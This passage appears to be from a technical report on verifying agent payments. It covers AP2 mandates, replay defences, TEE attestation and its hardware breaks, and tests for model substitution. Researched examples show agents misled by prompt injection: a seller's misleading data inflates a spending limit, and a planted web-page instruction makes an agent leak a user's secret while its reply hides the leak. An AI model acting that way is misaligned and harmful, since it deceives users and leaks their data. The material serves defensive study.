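3. The agent drafts both mandates and sends them to a "trusted surface", a confirmation screen that runs on ordinary code without a language model.
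4. The screen shows the order and the amount. The manager confirms, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates.
5. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and issues a payment token.
6. The agent sends this token and the Checkout Mandate to B. B compares the hash with the order it signed and starts the payment.
7. B's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order. B and the processor return signed receipts.

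Whom B has to trust depends on whose key is used to sign in step 4. If the manager signs with a digital credential from an issuer such as a bank, B has to trust the issuer, and the manager can use the credential with any agent. If the agent's provider signs with its own key after the manager consents on the provider's screen, setup is simpler, but B has to decide separately whether to trust each provider and must rely on the provider's claim that the manager agreed.

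B also has to find the right key. Under *AP2 Mandates* in the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a shopping protocol that can include AP2, B takes the key from the provider's published profile or from the payment credential. B must return an error if it finds no key or the signature is invalid.

### When the manager is absent

If the agent is to buy the gloves overnight, the manager approves "open" mandates in advance. These contain the agent's public key and limits on the purchase instead of a finished order. When the agent has found suitable gloves and B has signed the order, the agent signs "closed" mandates for that order with its private key. Each closed mandate includes a hash of the corresponding open mandate.

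B receives the open and closed Checkout Mandates, and the credential provider receives the two Payment Mandates. Both check the signatures and that the purchase is within the limits. Someone who copies an open mandate can't use it without the agent's private key. The design resembles a delegation chain with one handover, but AP2 doesn't yet specify how one shopping agent could pass a mandate to another.

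"Gloves, up to 5,000 euros, until Friday" has to be translated into AP2's terms. AP2's product rule lists product numbers and a quantity, and the order has to match them exactly. The hospital could permit 400 boxes of one of three listed products, but not just "gloves". The amount limit would be 500,000, because AP2 defines it in cents. One example in the documentation sets a maximum of 100.50, apparently in whole currency units, and software that confused the two units would be wrong by a factor of 100. The mandate could expire on Friday, although AP2 recommends the shortest period in which the agent can finish the task.

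B must refuse a mandate that contains a limit its software doesn't recognize. B can also return an error that brings the manager back to approve the finished order, which would help if the only gloves in stock cost 6,200 euros.

The weakest rule concerns using one open mandate for two orders. AP2 requires the agent to wait for a signed rejection of its first attempt before it tries again. Credential providers, card networks and payment processors may refuse overlapping purchases, but they don't have to. The binding requirement is therefore on the agent's own software, even though AP2 assumes that preventing prompt injection is "infeasible" and treats every agent as a possible attacker. AP2 suggests using ordinary code to protect the agent's key, which helps if the operator builds it properly, but B can't see whether the operator did.

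### Agent identity, consent and checkout

AP2 doesn't establish whose agent is calling, so the shopping protocol around it has to do that. Other payment protocols from around the same time solve different parts of the problem.

| Protocol | Main purpose | Use in the glove order |
|---|---|---|
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Identifies the agent | B can recognize the agent that sent the request |
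| Google's AP2 | Proves the payer's consent | B and the bank can check what the manager approved |
| Mastercard's Verifiable Intent | Proves the payer's consent | The manager can authorize the agent and control what it buys |
| OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol | Carries out the checkout | The agent can place and pay for the order |

*Protocol Deep Dive*, an online comparison that predates AP2's current version, describes Visa's protocol as a way to authenticate agents with signed HTTP requests and Web Bot Auth. It describes the OpenAI and Stripe protocol as a direct connection from a language model to a shop's checkout and Stripe's payment system, whereas AP2 is meant to record what was bought, by whom and under what conditions. Because the protocols do different jobs, a supplier could reasonably use more than one.

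Agent payments are in live use, but that doesn't show how widely sellers use the protocols for checking them. *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), a World Economic Forum article by the head of the FIDO Alliance, reports that Mastercard's payment programme, Agent Pay, already supports purchases in travel and retail, and that Visa's agent transactions went from pilot to real deployment within a year. This doesn't show how many sellers check Verifiable Intent records for Mastercard purchases or use the Trusted Agent Protocol to verify agents in Visa transactions. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) found no complete public deployment of AP2 to test.

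Google and Mastercard have contributed AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, which is now developing specifications from them. According to Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair FIDO's payments group, and OpenAI and Google are among the chairs of its agent authentication group. Every company behind the four protocols except Stripe therefore helps lead this work, but FIDO does not name Visa's protocol or the OpenAI and Stripe protocol among the contributions it is building on.

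Outside FIDO, EMVCo, which manages the specifications for chip cards, has asked for comments on a draft framework for card payments by agents. The framework would let the parties to a card payment see what the customer authorized. *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) reports on a separate effort to connect the three companies' protocols. B would benefit if these efforts converged, since it may otherwise have to support several formats for the same evidence.

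### Mandates used twice or in the wrong place

A genuine mandate can be reused in ways the hospital didn't authorize. An agent that gets no reply may send the same mandate again, and B may charge the hospital twice. A thief might copy a mandate from a log file. If suppliers B and D use the same payment processor, someone could present a mandate meant for B in a purchase from D.

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, simulated these cases. The researchers, who work at eBay, built a baseline verifier that checked only a mandate's signature and expiry date. They then added two checks. One computes a hash of the circumstances and compares it with the hash signed into the mandate:

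*c* = H(task, agent, seller, permitted action)

The other check rejects any mandate whose one-time number has already been used, like the nonce check for signed requests. It looks up and stores the number in a single step, so two copies that arrive together can't both pass.

| Verifier | Same mandate, same purchase again | Mandate moved to another task or seller |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry only | Accepts | Accepts |
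| With one-time numbers | Refuses | Accepts |
| With the context hash | Accepts | Refuses |
| With both | Refuses | Refuses |

In the test reported with *N* = 5,000, the baseline stopped 0% of the attacks and the full verifier stopped 100%, without refusing any valid requests. The design made these results almost certain, because a verifier that keeps no record of past mandates can't detect a repeat. The time and memory measurements are more informative. At 10,000 requests per second, the full check took about 3.7 milliseconds, including 2.5 for the signature. The list of used numbers needed about 12 MB of memory at its peak.

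The proposed verifier needs little storage because it deletes each number after a short window, 60 seconds by default, and rejects any mandate older than that. This works for a closed mandate that the agent signs at the moment of purchase, but not for an open mandate that is valid until Friday, because the verifier would have to store records of earlier uses for days.

Lan and colleagues tested the approach before version 0.2 appeared. The new version ties each mandate to one signed order, and its sample closed mandates contain an intended recipient and a one-time number. But Aviv and colleagues still list replay as a threat in version 0.2, rating it 6.3 out of 10 for a single agent and 6.7 where several agents could use the same approval at once. Both scores are medium and assume that the operator has added no protections.

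### Valid signatures on the wrong terms

Aviv and colleagues looked at the whole purchase, including what happens before anyone signs. They catalogued 48 threats, rated eight of them high in at least one type of deployment, and demonstrated all eight on a test system they built.

In one demonstration, a user wants to spend at most 50 dollars on a camera. A dishonest seller supplies misleading product data, which leads the agent to draft an open mandate with a limit of 80 dollars and no restriction on who may receive the money. The confirmation screen describes the extra 30 dollars as headroom for the checkout, and the user approves. The seller then charges 80 dollars for the same camera, and every signature and limit check succeeds.

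The attack also depended on a change to the agent's instructions that weakened the rule for when to warn the user. Aviv and colleagues recommend moving that rule into fixed code outside the model. The confirmation screen should show the exact maximum and whether a restriction on sellers is missing, and it should reject any limit above the one the user set.

A mandate's limits cap the damage even when a planted instruction misleads the agent, as AP2's documentation argues, but here the attacker influenced those limits before the user signed them. For the glove order, the hospital would be safer if the manager, rather than the agent, typed "5,000 euros" into the confirmation screen.

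Two other demonstrations exploit services that several companies share. In the first, a competitor connects a tool with a name similar to the real one, learns the details of live purchases, and gets the credential provider to act on them. This works because the credential provider trusts the connection without checking the caller's role. The remedy is to tie each tool name to one server and have callers sign their role and the transaction number. In the second, a credential provider that serves many merchants does not keep their approvals separate, which exposes one merchant's payment tokens to another.

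Since these tests ran on a purpose-built system, they establish that the attacks are possible but not how many real deployments would be vulnerable. The ratings are also less exact than they look. Each averages a standard severity score with a score for agent-related factors, then multiplies the result by 0.97. For misleading data before signing, this gives

(8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 ≈ 7.2

and "high" begins at 7.0. Had the researchers scored one agent-related factor half a point lower, the result would have been 6.9, or "medium".

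### Can the manager commit the hospital?

AP2 is designed mainly for individual shoppers. One of its sample credentials shows a card's last four digits and its network. With such a credential, B could verify that the holder of a hospital card approved the gloves. As with an OAuth token, B couldn't tell whether the manager may spend the hospital's money. It also couldn't tell whether a second person had to sign or whether the department has used up its budget.

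*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies had this problem long before AI agents. A finance director's login may still work after the company has reduced the director's powers. Two people may approve one payment file on screen while the bank receives a different one. Banks and companies have internal controls for such cases, but an outside party can't check them.

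The authors, all executives at the identity company ChainIT, propose the Authority Protocol. For the gloves, it would work roughly as follows.

1. The hospital keeps a versioned record of who may act for it, for what purpose, within what limits and with whose additional approval.
2. The manager, whose powers come from this record, grants the agent a narrower permission: gloves from supplier B, up to 5,000 euros.
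3. The agent proposes an order. The system hashes its exact details, including the payer, the seller, the destination account and the amount.
4. The system checks whether the manager's powers and the agent's permission are still current and cover this order.
5. It reserves the money against the budget.
6. It issues a credential that works once, for this order only, and only with the agent's current key.
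7. The payment service checks the credential against the payment and marks it as used in the same step.

Within these limits, the agent can buy without approval. A new seller, a changed bank account or a higher amount requires approval from a person with independent authority for that payment. The approval covers only the order with the approved hash. Before any money moves, ten conditions must all hold, including valid authority, reserved funds and an unused credential.

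### One budget, several purchases

The reservation in step 5 is the remedy that Zhou and Zhang recommend for agents that share a budget. The system must check

spent + reserved + new order ≤ limit

and add the new order to the reserved amount before it handles the next request.

AP2 has a budget rule for mandates that an agent may use repeatedly. The verifier adds up earlier payments and refuses a new one that would take the total over the budget. This works well for a single mandate, and it is easier to enforce than a total across the offline tokens described earlier, because the credential provider takes part in every payment. But AP2's total doesn't include purchases that other staff and agents make from the same department's budget under other mandates, perhaps through another bank.

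The Authority Protocol could cover them, but only if every purchase goes through the same system. If the accounts office paid an invoice by ordinary bank transfer, the recorded budget would be higher than the amount actually left. Keeping a shared total also requires contacting that system for each payment, which conflicts with Reece's requirement that B can decide without calling the hospital's side.

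B would have to trust both the hospital's record of who may spend what and the company that runs the checks. Blackburn and colleagues intend ChainIT's own payment platform to enforce the rules, though another company's payment software could do so. Their paper describes an illustrative scenario but no evaluation, so there are no published measurements of whether the reservations hold under heavy load or how often the system would block a legitimate order. Until both sides have such a system, B and the hospital can agree in the supply contract on who may order and up to what amount, and B can call the hospital's finance office about anything larger.

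## Can hardware prove which model the agent runs?

None of the credentials described so far shows supplier B which model placed the order. Hospital A could name the model in a signed statement, but B would have to trust the hospital. With remote attestation, the processor that runs the agent signs the statement instead.

The processor needs a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area that can attest to the software loaded into it. On current servers, a TEE usually contains a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the hardware encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the server's operating system never has.

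TEEs let customers process sensitive data on a cloud company's servers without exposing it to that company. Supplier B would instead use the evidence from a TEE to check what the hospital is running, on a machine the hospital may own.

### From challenge to decision

RFC 9334, which the IETF published in 2023, separates three roles in remote attestation. The attester produces evidence about itself, the verifier assesses that evidence, and the relying party uses the result to make a decision. In the glove order, the attester is the machine that runs the agent, and supplier B is the relying party. B can also act as the verifier or use a verification service it trusts.

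1. B sends the machine a random value *n* that it has never used before. Without this value, the hospital could replay a report from last month, when the machine still ran the approved model.
2. The machine retrieves its measurement *M*, a hash of the virtual machine's initial software. The processor computed it when the virtual machine started.
3. The processor signs a report that contains both *M* and *n*.
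4. The verifier checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates up to the processor's manufacturer, whose public key is the trust anchor.
5. The verifier checks that *n* is the value B sent and compares *M* with the expected measurement.
6. B decides whether to accept the order.

The signed report can include other data too. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, present Omega, a system for running agents inside TEEs. In simplified form, its processor produces the signature

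*s* = Sign(*sk*(chip), *M*, *n*, H(*g*), H(*pk*))

Here *g* is a separate report produced by the graphics processor (GPU), and *pk* is a new public key that Omega generates inside the TEE. The GPU does most of the model's calculations, and the hash of *g* ties it to this virtual machine. The user then uses *pk* to agree on an encryption key with Omega, so later messages don't need new checks.

### What the report has to cover

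The processor's report contains a hash of a virtual machine's software, not the name of a model. B can draw a conclusion about the model only if the evidence covers everything between the processor and the weights.

| Layer | What the evidence must show | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine | Which operating system started | A modified system could give false answers about everything it runs |
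| Serving software | Which programs run, and with which start commands | The software could load a different model or forward requests elsewhere |
| GPU | Its firmware, and that its protected mode is on | The server's owner could read or change the calculations |
| Weight files | Their hashes, compared before loading | Approved software could run an unapproved model |

A GPU's attestation report alone doesn't identify the model. *PAL\*M* (2026), which describes a way to attest to properties of generative models, explains that Nvidia's H100 measures its own configuration, such as its firmware and whether it is in confidential mode. The GPU receives the model's weights later, so these measurements don't cover them.

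*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) shows how attestation can cover the weights. Its system, CORDE, runs an open-weight model, Qwen3-32B, on an H100. The virtual machine's attestation covers the hashes of its programs and their start commands. The weights are downloaded separately, but the attested software already contains the expected file hashes. Before the model can start, a loader hashes the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units that the model processes. The loader refuses any file whose hash doesn't match.

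If *h* is the expected hash and *W* the downloaded weights, the reasoning is

*M* = H(software that contains *h*), and the software loads *W* only if H(*W*) = *h*

B receives *M*, but the conclusion about *W* depends on how the loader works. The processor would also sign the measurement of a loader that accepted any file. Someone therefore has to read the loader's code, confirm that it enforces the rule and record its measurement.

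In CORDE, a program inside the attested virtual machine checks the GPU's report, and the model starts only if the check succeeds. The user has less to check but has to trust that program. Omega instead passes the GPU's report on to the user, who can verify it directly.

Omega gathers its evidence in stages. The processor measures a small program called the trusted monitor, which then measures each part of the system software before it runs. Startup stops if a measurement differs from the expected value. Omega later measures the agent's code, the model and any adapters. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves, so a hash of the base model alone would miss it. The same technique can cover an agent's instructions and tools.

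For each task, Omega also hashes the input, the user's policy and the result, and combines them with the stored measurements of the model and other components. This could connect the glove order itself to a model, so it is more useful to supplier B than a startup report, which shows only that the machine was running the model.

The hardware evidence is also incomplete for models that need several GPUs. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) examines Nvidia's Blackwell B300, where several customers can share the network that connects the GPUs. A customer can verify the virtual machine and each GPU's mode, but the evidence doesn't yet cover the software that manages this network or the routes it sets up.

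All of this assumes that the agent and the model run on the same attested system. If the hospital runs the agent's software but buys access to a model over the internet, a report on the hospital's machine doesn't show which model answered. The agent's software could require a report from the model service before connecting, and B could then use the agent's measurement to confirm that the software includes this check. Two of CORDE's own services check each other's measurements in this way before they exchange data.

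### Performance costs

Starting a protected virtual machine for each agent takes about 18 seconds, according to Bodea and colleagues, and AMD's technology allows only about 500 such machines per server. The delay hardly matters for a purchasing agent that runs all week, but it would add more than half to the running time of a 30-second subagent. In a simulation with 10,000 agents, the median agent waited 1.8 seconds to start, about twice as long as with ordinary software containers. The slowest 1% waited more than 38 seconds.

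Omega reduces these delays by putting many agents in one protected virtual machine and using the processor's privilege levels to separate them. It also reuses the measurements of parts that haven't changed. Bodea and colleagues report that Omega performs as well as unprotected deployments.

CORDE's main feature, a log that records each piece of user data before it leaves the protected system, raised the mean time per task from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds, or 0.44%, across 723 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark for agents that use apps. The comparison system also ran inside a TEE, so this figure excludes the TEE's own overhead. *The Serialized Bridge* summarizes earlier measurements of that overhead on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, which include the H100. Models ran at close to normal speed when they spent most of their time on calculation, but slowed down when they had to move a lot of data. For an agent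 that places a few orders a day, neither slowdown would be a strong reason to avoid attestation.

### The hash identifies weights, not behaviour

Even if every measurement matches, B knows only which files are running. Shiina and colleagues give an example from their own system. A user told an agent a secret and asked it not to share it, then asked for a café's opening hours. The agent was running the approved model throughout, but it followed an instruction planted in the café's web page and sent the secret to an outside address. Its reply to the user gave only the opening hours. CORDE had logged the outgoing message, so the user could find out what had happened, but attestation didn't make the agent any harder to mislead.

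Hashes also don't show how similar two models are. If a developer changes a single weight, the new hash looks unrelated to the old one. B can't tell from the hash whether the hospital has installed a minor correction, a model fine-tuned to spend more, or a different product. B has to treat any new version as unknown until someone tests it.

### Who publishes the expected values?

Supplier B needs a trustworthy source for the hashes it compares. If the weights are open, anyone can download the files and compute their hashes. A company that keeps its weights secret could still publish a hash, because nobody can feasibly reconstruct the weights from it. B would have to trust the company to publish the hash of the model that it tested.

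The software is harder to verify because each operator may build its own version. In CORDE, the provider publishes the expected measurements, but Shiina and colleagues leave open how users should confirm that these belong to correctly written software. Users could review the code or rely on an outside auditor. The provider could also put the measurements in a transparency log, a public record that makes later changes detectable, as Apple does for its Private Cloud Compute service. Such a log would stop the hospital from showing different measurements to different suppliers, but not from publishing the measurement of a bad loader. If nobody outside the hospital has examined the software, B is still relying on the hospital's own claims about it.

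A security fix changes the measurement, so a supplier with hundreds of customers would need new expected values whenever one of them updates its software. If B is slow to add them, it will refuse orders from the customers who install fixes promptly. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, lists software updates among the challenges of systems that use attestation. If many hospitals shared one standard agent platform, keeping up with updates would be manageable, since B would need only one set of values.

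### Evidence from the wrong machine

A genuine report can also come from a machine other than the one placing the order. Suppose the hospital runs the approved model on one server and a cheaper model on another. The second server receives B's challenge, forwards it to the first and passes the answer back. B sees a fresh, valid report and then accepts an order from the server running the cheaper model.

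Preventing this requires tying the evidence to the connection that carries the order. Omega includes the hash of *pk* in the report for this purpose. Another approach, attested TLS, combines attestation with the encryption that web connections already use.

SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that attested TLS doesn't reliably stop an attacker from diverting a client to a compromised machine after the client has verified a genuine one. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of binding the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw affects Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast. SC Media attributes the flaw to the protocol's focus on whether the software is intact rather than on where the server is.

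Sardar's team studied clients that check servers, but supplier B would be a server checking a client. B would still depend on the same kind of binding, so it shouldn't assume that a key in the report is enough. The IETF's SEAT working group is now including formal verification, a mathematical analysis of the whole exchange, in its standards for attested connections.

### Which commercial services provide this evidence?

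*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 methods of governing deployed AI models by how ready they are for use. One is attestation that would let an outside party confirm which model produced an answer. Ansari examined the documentation of four large providers as of 22 May 2026.

| Provider | Infrastructure it offered | Attestation through its model service |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Protected virtual machines and an attestation service | None for Gemini or partner models on Vertex AI |
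| Amazon | Nitro Enclaves, a TEE without GPU protection | None on Bedrock |
| OpenAI | None documented | None documented |
| Anthropic | None documented | None documented |

So a hospital that bought access to a model from any of these services in May could not obtain such a report for supplier B. Ansari rates the method as near-term, roughly two to three years away, and attributes the gap to the providers' product decisions rather than missing technology.

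The survey excluded Microsoft's OpenAI service as essentially OpenAI's product with Microsoft's business controls. Later that year, Shiina and colleagues named Microsoft's Azure AI Confidential Inferencing, which dates from 2024, as already using TEEs. They added that OpenAI and Anthropic have similar efforts under way, citing an OpenAI announcement from September 2026 and Anthropic research from June 2025. Tetali calls the field "an open area of exploration", which suggests that at least OpenAI doesn't regard its design as settled.

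These efforts are mainly about privacy, so they may not help supplier B. Such a service proves to its customer that the customer's data is safe. The customer here is the hospital, which would have to pass B's challenge to the provider and return evidence that covers this particular order. Meta's Private Processing has the same limitation, since it serves the people whose messages it handles.

Today, the hospital can rent a protected virtual machine with an H100 and run an open-weight model on it, as Shiina and colleagues did on Microsoft's Azure cloud. It can then get the processor's evidence without help from the model's developer. But it has to operate the model itself and can't use the proprietary models that the large providers offer only as a service.

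### Attacks on the hardware

Attestation relies on the assumptions that only a genuine processor can sign a report and that the processor signs only true measurements. Since October 2025, researchers have broken both assumptions on widely used servers.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an attack that the researchers disclosed that October. They placed a device called an interposer between a server's processor and its memory and observed the encrypted data passing through. These servers encrypt the same data to the same result each time, so the researchers could recognize repeated values and work out secret keys. The equipment cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had estimated about $170,000 for such a setup. The attack also requires control of the server's operating system.

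Researchers extracted the key used to sign attestation reports from a fully updated Intel machine. Anyone with that key can sign a report for any software, on any computer, without a TEE. Supplier B's verifier would find a valid signature, a fresh random value and the expected measurement in such a report, although the hospital could be running any model. The researchers also presented a GPU report from a different computer as their own, and passed Nvidia's attestation while running workloads with no TEE protection. They extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors.

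*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an interposer that interferes with memory rather than observing it. It discards selected writes, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. Encryption doesn't reveal this because the old data still decrypts correctly. The parts cost $159. The attacker needs control of the server's software and one brief visit to the machine to install the device.

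On Intel TDX, the researchers used this to replace the measurement of their own virtual machine with that of a legitimate one. The processor then signed a valid report containing the false measurement. A manufacturer that learned of a key stolen through TEE.fail could stop accepting it, but this attack uses a genuine processor and steals no key. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports the researchers' claim that DDRop is the first interposer attack to alter data on an up-to-date TDX system rather than only read it. TDX's optional mode with stronger memory protection doesn't prevent the forged measurement.

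Some attacks need no physical access. *Mior* (2026) describes a software attack on AMD SEV-SNP. The server's owner redirects memory traffic during startup so that important protections are never set up, and can then forge valid attestation reports. Another software attack, *SKYFALL*, leaks data from protected virtual machines on AMD processors.

| Attack | Affected TEEs | Access needed | Effect on attestation |
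|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Intel TDX and SGX (an Intel TEE for single programs), AMD SEV-SNP | Physical access and control of the server's software | On Intel, a stolen key signs false reports anywhere |
| DDRop | Intel TDX and Scalable SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | One brief visit and control of the server's software | On Intel TDX, a genuine processor signs a false measurement |
| *Mior* | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the server's software | The attacker can forge valid reports |
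| *SKYFALL* | AMD SEV-SNP | Privileged software on the server | It leaks protected data, but its authors' summary lists no forged reports |

Intel and AMD don't intend to defend against interposers. Intel's announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues add that, according to Intel, a software update can't change how current processors encrypt memory. Nvidia acknowledged the problem after the researchers reported it in June 2025, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*. De Meulemeester and colleagues informed Intel and AMD before publishing DDRop, and AMD assigned SKYFALL the vulnerability number CVE-2026-40671.

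Excluding physical attacks is reasonable if a cloud company guards the building and the customer trusts it to do so. It makes less sense when the machine's owner is the party B wants to check. Chuang and colleagues make this criticism of blockchain projects that let anyone join with their own hardware as long as it passes attestation. Omega and *PAL\*M* also exclude physical attacks, so neither would protect B from a hospital that tampered with its own server.

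Some affected projects now verify where a machine is, or accept only specific processors that they know are in secure locations. Supplier B could likewise accept reports only from machines in a known cloud company's data centre. A hospital that rents a protected virtual machine there can't open the server and doesn't control the software underneath, so it couldn't carry out any of these attacks without inside help. B would then depend on the cloud company's staff and supply chain, which De Meulemeester and colleagues name as two possible routes to the hardware.

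If the server is in the hospital's own basement, a valid report still helps against honest mistakes, such as a technician installing the wrong model. B should give it little more weight than the hospital's signed statement as protection against deliberate deception. Few hospitals would have a reason to forge a report for 5,000 euros' worth of gloves, but a fraudster could forge reports for many orders with one extracted Intel key.

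## Can the model be checked without special hardware?

Without a trustworthy hardware report, a checker can still study the model's output, rerun the same input on another copy of the model, or ask for a mathematical proof of the computation. Researchers developed these methods mainly for customers who doubt their model provider. If Hospital A buys access to a model over the internet and the provider switches to a cheaper one without saying so, the hospital may in good faith tell supplier B that its agent runs the original model.

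*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider can secretly save money. The provider can send requests to a smaller model when demand is high, store the weights with fewer bits (quantization), drop part of the text the model should read, or return a cached answer to a similar question. The customer receives only text, which looks normal in every case.

### How often do services substitute models?

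An endpoint is the model that a service offers at one address. According to *AgentProv* (2026), Gao, Liang and Guestrin flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models as differing from the reference. Most later tests build on their 2024 work on "model equality testing".

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined resellers that offer proprietary models in regions where the developers don't sell them. They found 17 such services used in 187 research papers and tested 24 endpoints at three popular ones. Eleven endpoints failed an identity test, and three more deviated substantially from the official model. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers.

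Four of the 11 failures don't look like cost-cutting, because the test pointed to a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash in place of 2.0 Flash. When Zhang and colleagues tried the test on endpoints they controlled, it wrongly flagged honest endpoints (those serving the advertised model) 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions. At that false-positive rate, testing 24 honest endpoints would produce about one false alarm, so test errors alone are unlikely to explain 11 failures.

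*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested 10 gateways, which sell access to many companies' models through one account. Nine offered GPT-5. A classifier recognized 97% of answers from OpenAI's own service as GPT-5, while the share for the nine gateways ranged from 13% to 97% and was below half for three of them. Neither audit drew a random sample, so the rates don't apply to the whole market, and especially not to developers' own services.

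Even a real difference may have an innocent cause. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) compared 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model. Their test, IRIS, found differences in 14 pairs. They attribute these differences to quantization and low-level software.

### A test with 100 random digits

IRIS asks for random numbers, because each model has its own habits when it tries to be random. Suppose hospital A asks its model service for a random digit 100 times. A trusted copy of the advertised model answers "7" 30% of the time, and a cheaper model does so 50% of the time. The hospital decides beforehand to raise an alarm at 40 or more sevens. If *X* is the number of sevens, then

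P(*X* ≥ 40) ≈ 2% for the advertised model
P(*X* ≥ 40) ≈ 98% for the cheaper one

The hospital would accuse an honest service about once in 50 tests and almost always catch a complete switch. But a service could send one request in ten to the cheaper model. The expected share of sevens would then be 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 50% = 32%, and the same test would raise an alarm only about 6% of the time. The hospital would need roughly 3,300 answers to tell 32% from 30% with a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection.

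Gao, Liang and Guestrin's test compares whole answers instead of counting one digit. The checker sends the same prompts to the service and to a reference copy, and measures the similarity *k* of two answers by how many positions they have in common. If *x* and *x′* are answers from the service and *y* and *y′* are from the reference, the test computes

*D* = average *k*(*x*, *x′*) + average *k*(*y*, *y′*) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*)

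*D* stays near zero if the same model wrote both sets of answers, and grows if answers resemble others in their own set more than those in the other set. In the controlled trial by Zhang and colleagues, this test wrongly flagged honest endpoints 4.67% of the time and missed 18.67% of substitutions.

### What later tests changed

An honest service may run a model differently from the checker. It may penalize repetition, add its own instructions or choose a different temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are. A test that ignores these differences will wrongly flag honest services, but one that just tolerates larger differences may miss all the dishonest ones. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, adjusted Gao, Liang and Guestrin's test to accept a range of legitimate settings. With 200 requests, the adjusted test never detected a service that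 substituted 10% of its answers.

*API-TAIL*'s own test measures how surprising each answer is to the advertised model. For token *t*, let *s* be its surprise (the negative logarithm of its probability), *H* the average surprise the model would expect there, and *σ*² the variance. The score for the whole answer is

*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √(Σ*σ*²)

The checker finds the temperature at which the scores of all 200 answers balance around zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. Changing the settings shifts all the scores together, so this adjustment removes most of the shift. But a substitute model produces some answers that look odd at any temperature.

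On 26 honest endpoints, this test raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time. It detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and request type, for less than $0.16 in fees per audit. It did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, and in one combination it never detected 10% substitution of this kind. The test needs the advertised model's weights, so an outsider can't use it on proprietary models.

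A dishonest provider could also recognize specially constructed test prompts and send only those to the real model, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns. A request for a random digit is easy to recognize. The paper's test needs only one answer per prompt from the service, which the checker ranks among answers from a local copy of the real model. If the service is honest, every rank is equally likely.

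Before contacting the suspect service, IRIS calculates how many questions it will need. For pairs of models that it can distinguish well enough, it detected 30% substitution 85% of the time on average, with 1.7% false alarms. It can also identify the substitute if that model is in its library.

Identifying a model from a library in this way is called fingerprinting. Lin and colleagues built their fingerprints from 55 questions on mathematics, science, past events and geography. They recorded features such as whether the answer was right, how it was formatted and how many steps the reasoning took. On official services, the fingerprints distinguished 24 models well, with an average F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 0.968. But a provider can prepare for fingerprinting too. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite work showing that fine-tuning can make a weaker model imitate a stronger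 one's fingerprint.

### Rerunning the model

In a replay check, the provider records an input and its answer, and a verifier runs the input again on the declared model. The two answers may differ even if the provider is honest. Computers round decimal numbers after each step, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*). The order of the additions depends on the hardware, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. If two possible next words are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may change too.

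Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, measured the size of this problem for nine models from seven providers. Zhou set the temperature to zero, which removes deliberate randomness, and made 15,120 comparisons using

match = positions with the same character / length of the longer answer

| Comparison | Average match |
|---|---|
| Two answers from the same model, across all nine | 0.538 |
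| Answers from two different models | 0.114 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with itself | 0.987 |
| GPT-4.1 with itself | 0.617 |
| DeepSeek V3 with itself | 0.225 |
| Kimi K2.5 with itself | 0.169 |

Replay could work well for Claude Haiku 4.5, but Kimi K2.5's answers resemble each other only slightly more than answers from two unrelated models do. This is partly because of how similarity is measured, since one extra word near the beginning shifts every later character. Zhou's best cut-off across all the models was 0.146, at which the false-alarm and miss rates add up to about 43%, far too high to judge a service by one answer.

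More checks help. Zhou fine-tuned three open models to contain hidden malicious behaviour, and ten prompts were enough to detect the change 99.1% of the time. Zhou also calculates what a long run of successful checks would prove. If a substitute passes *n* checks in a row, then with 99% confidence the share *f* of requests on which it would fail the check is at most

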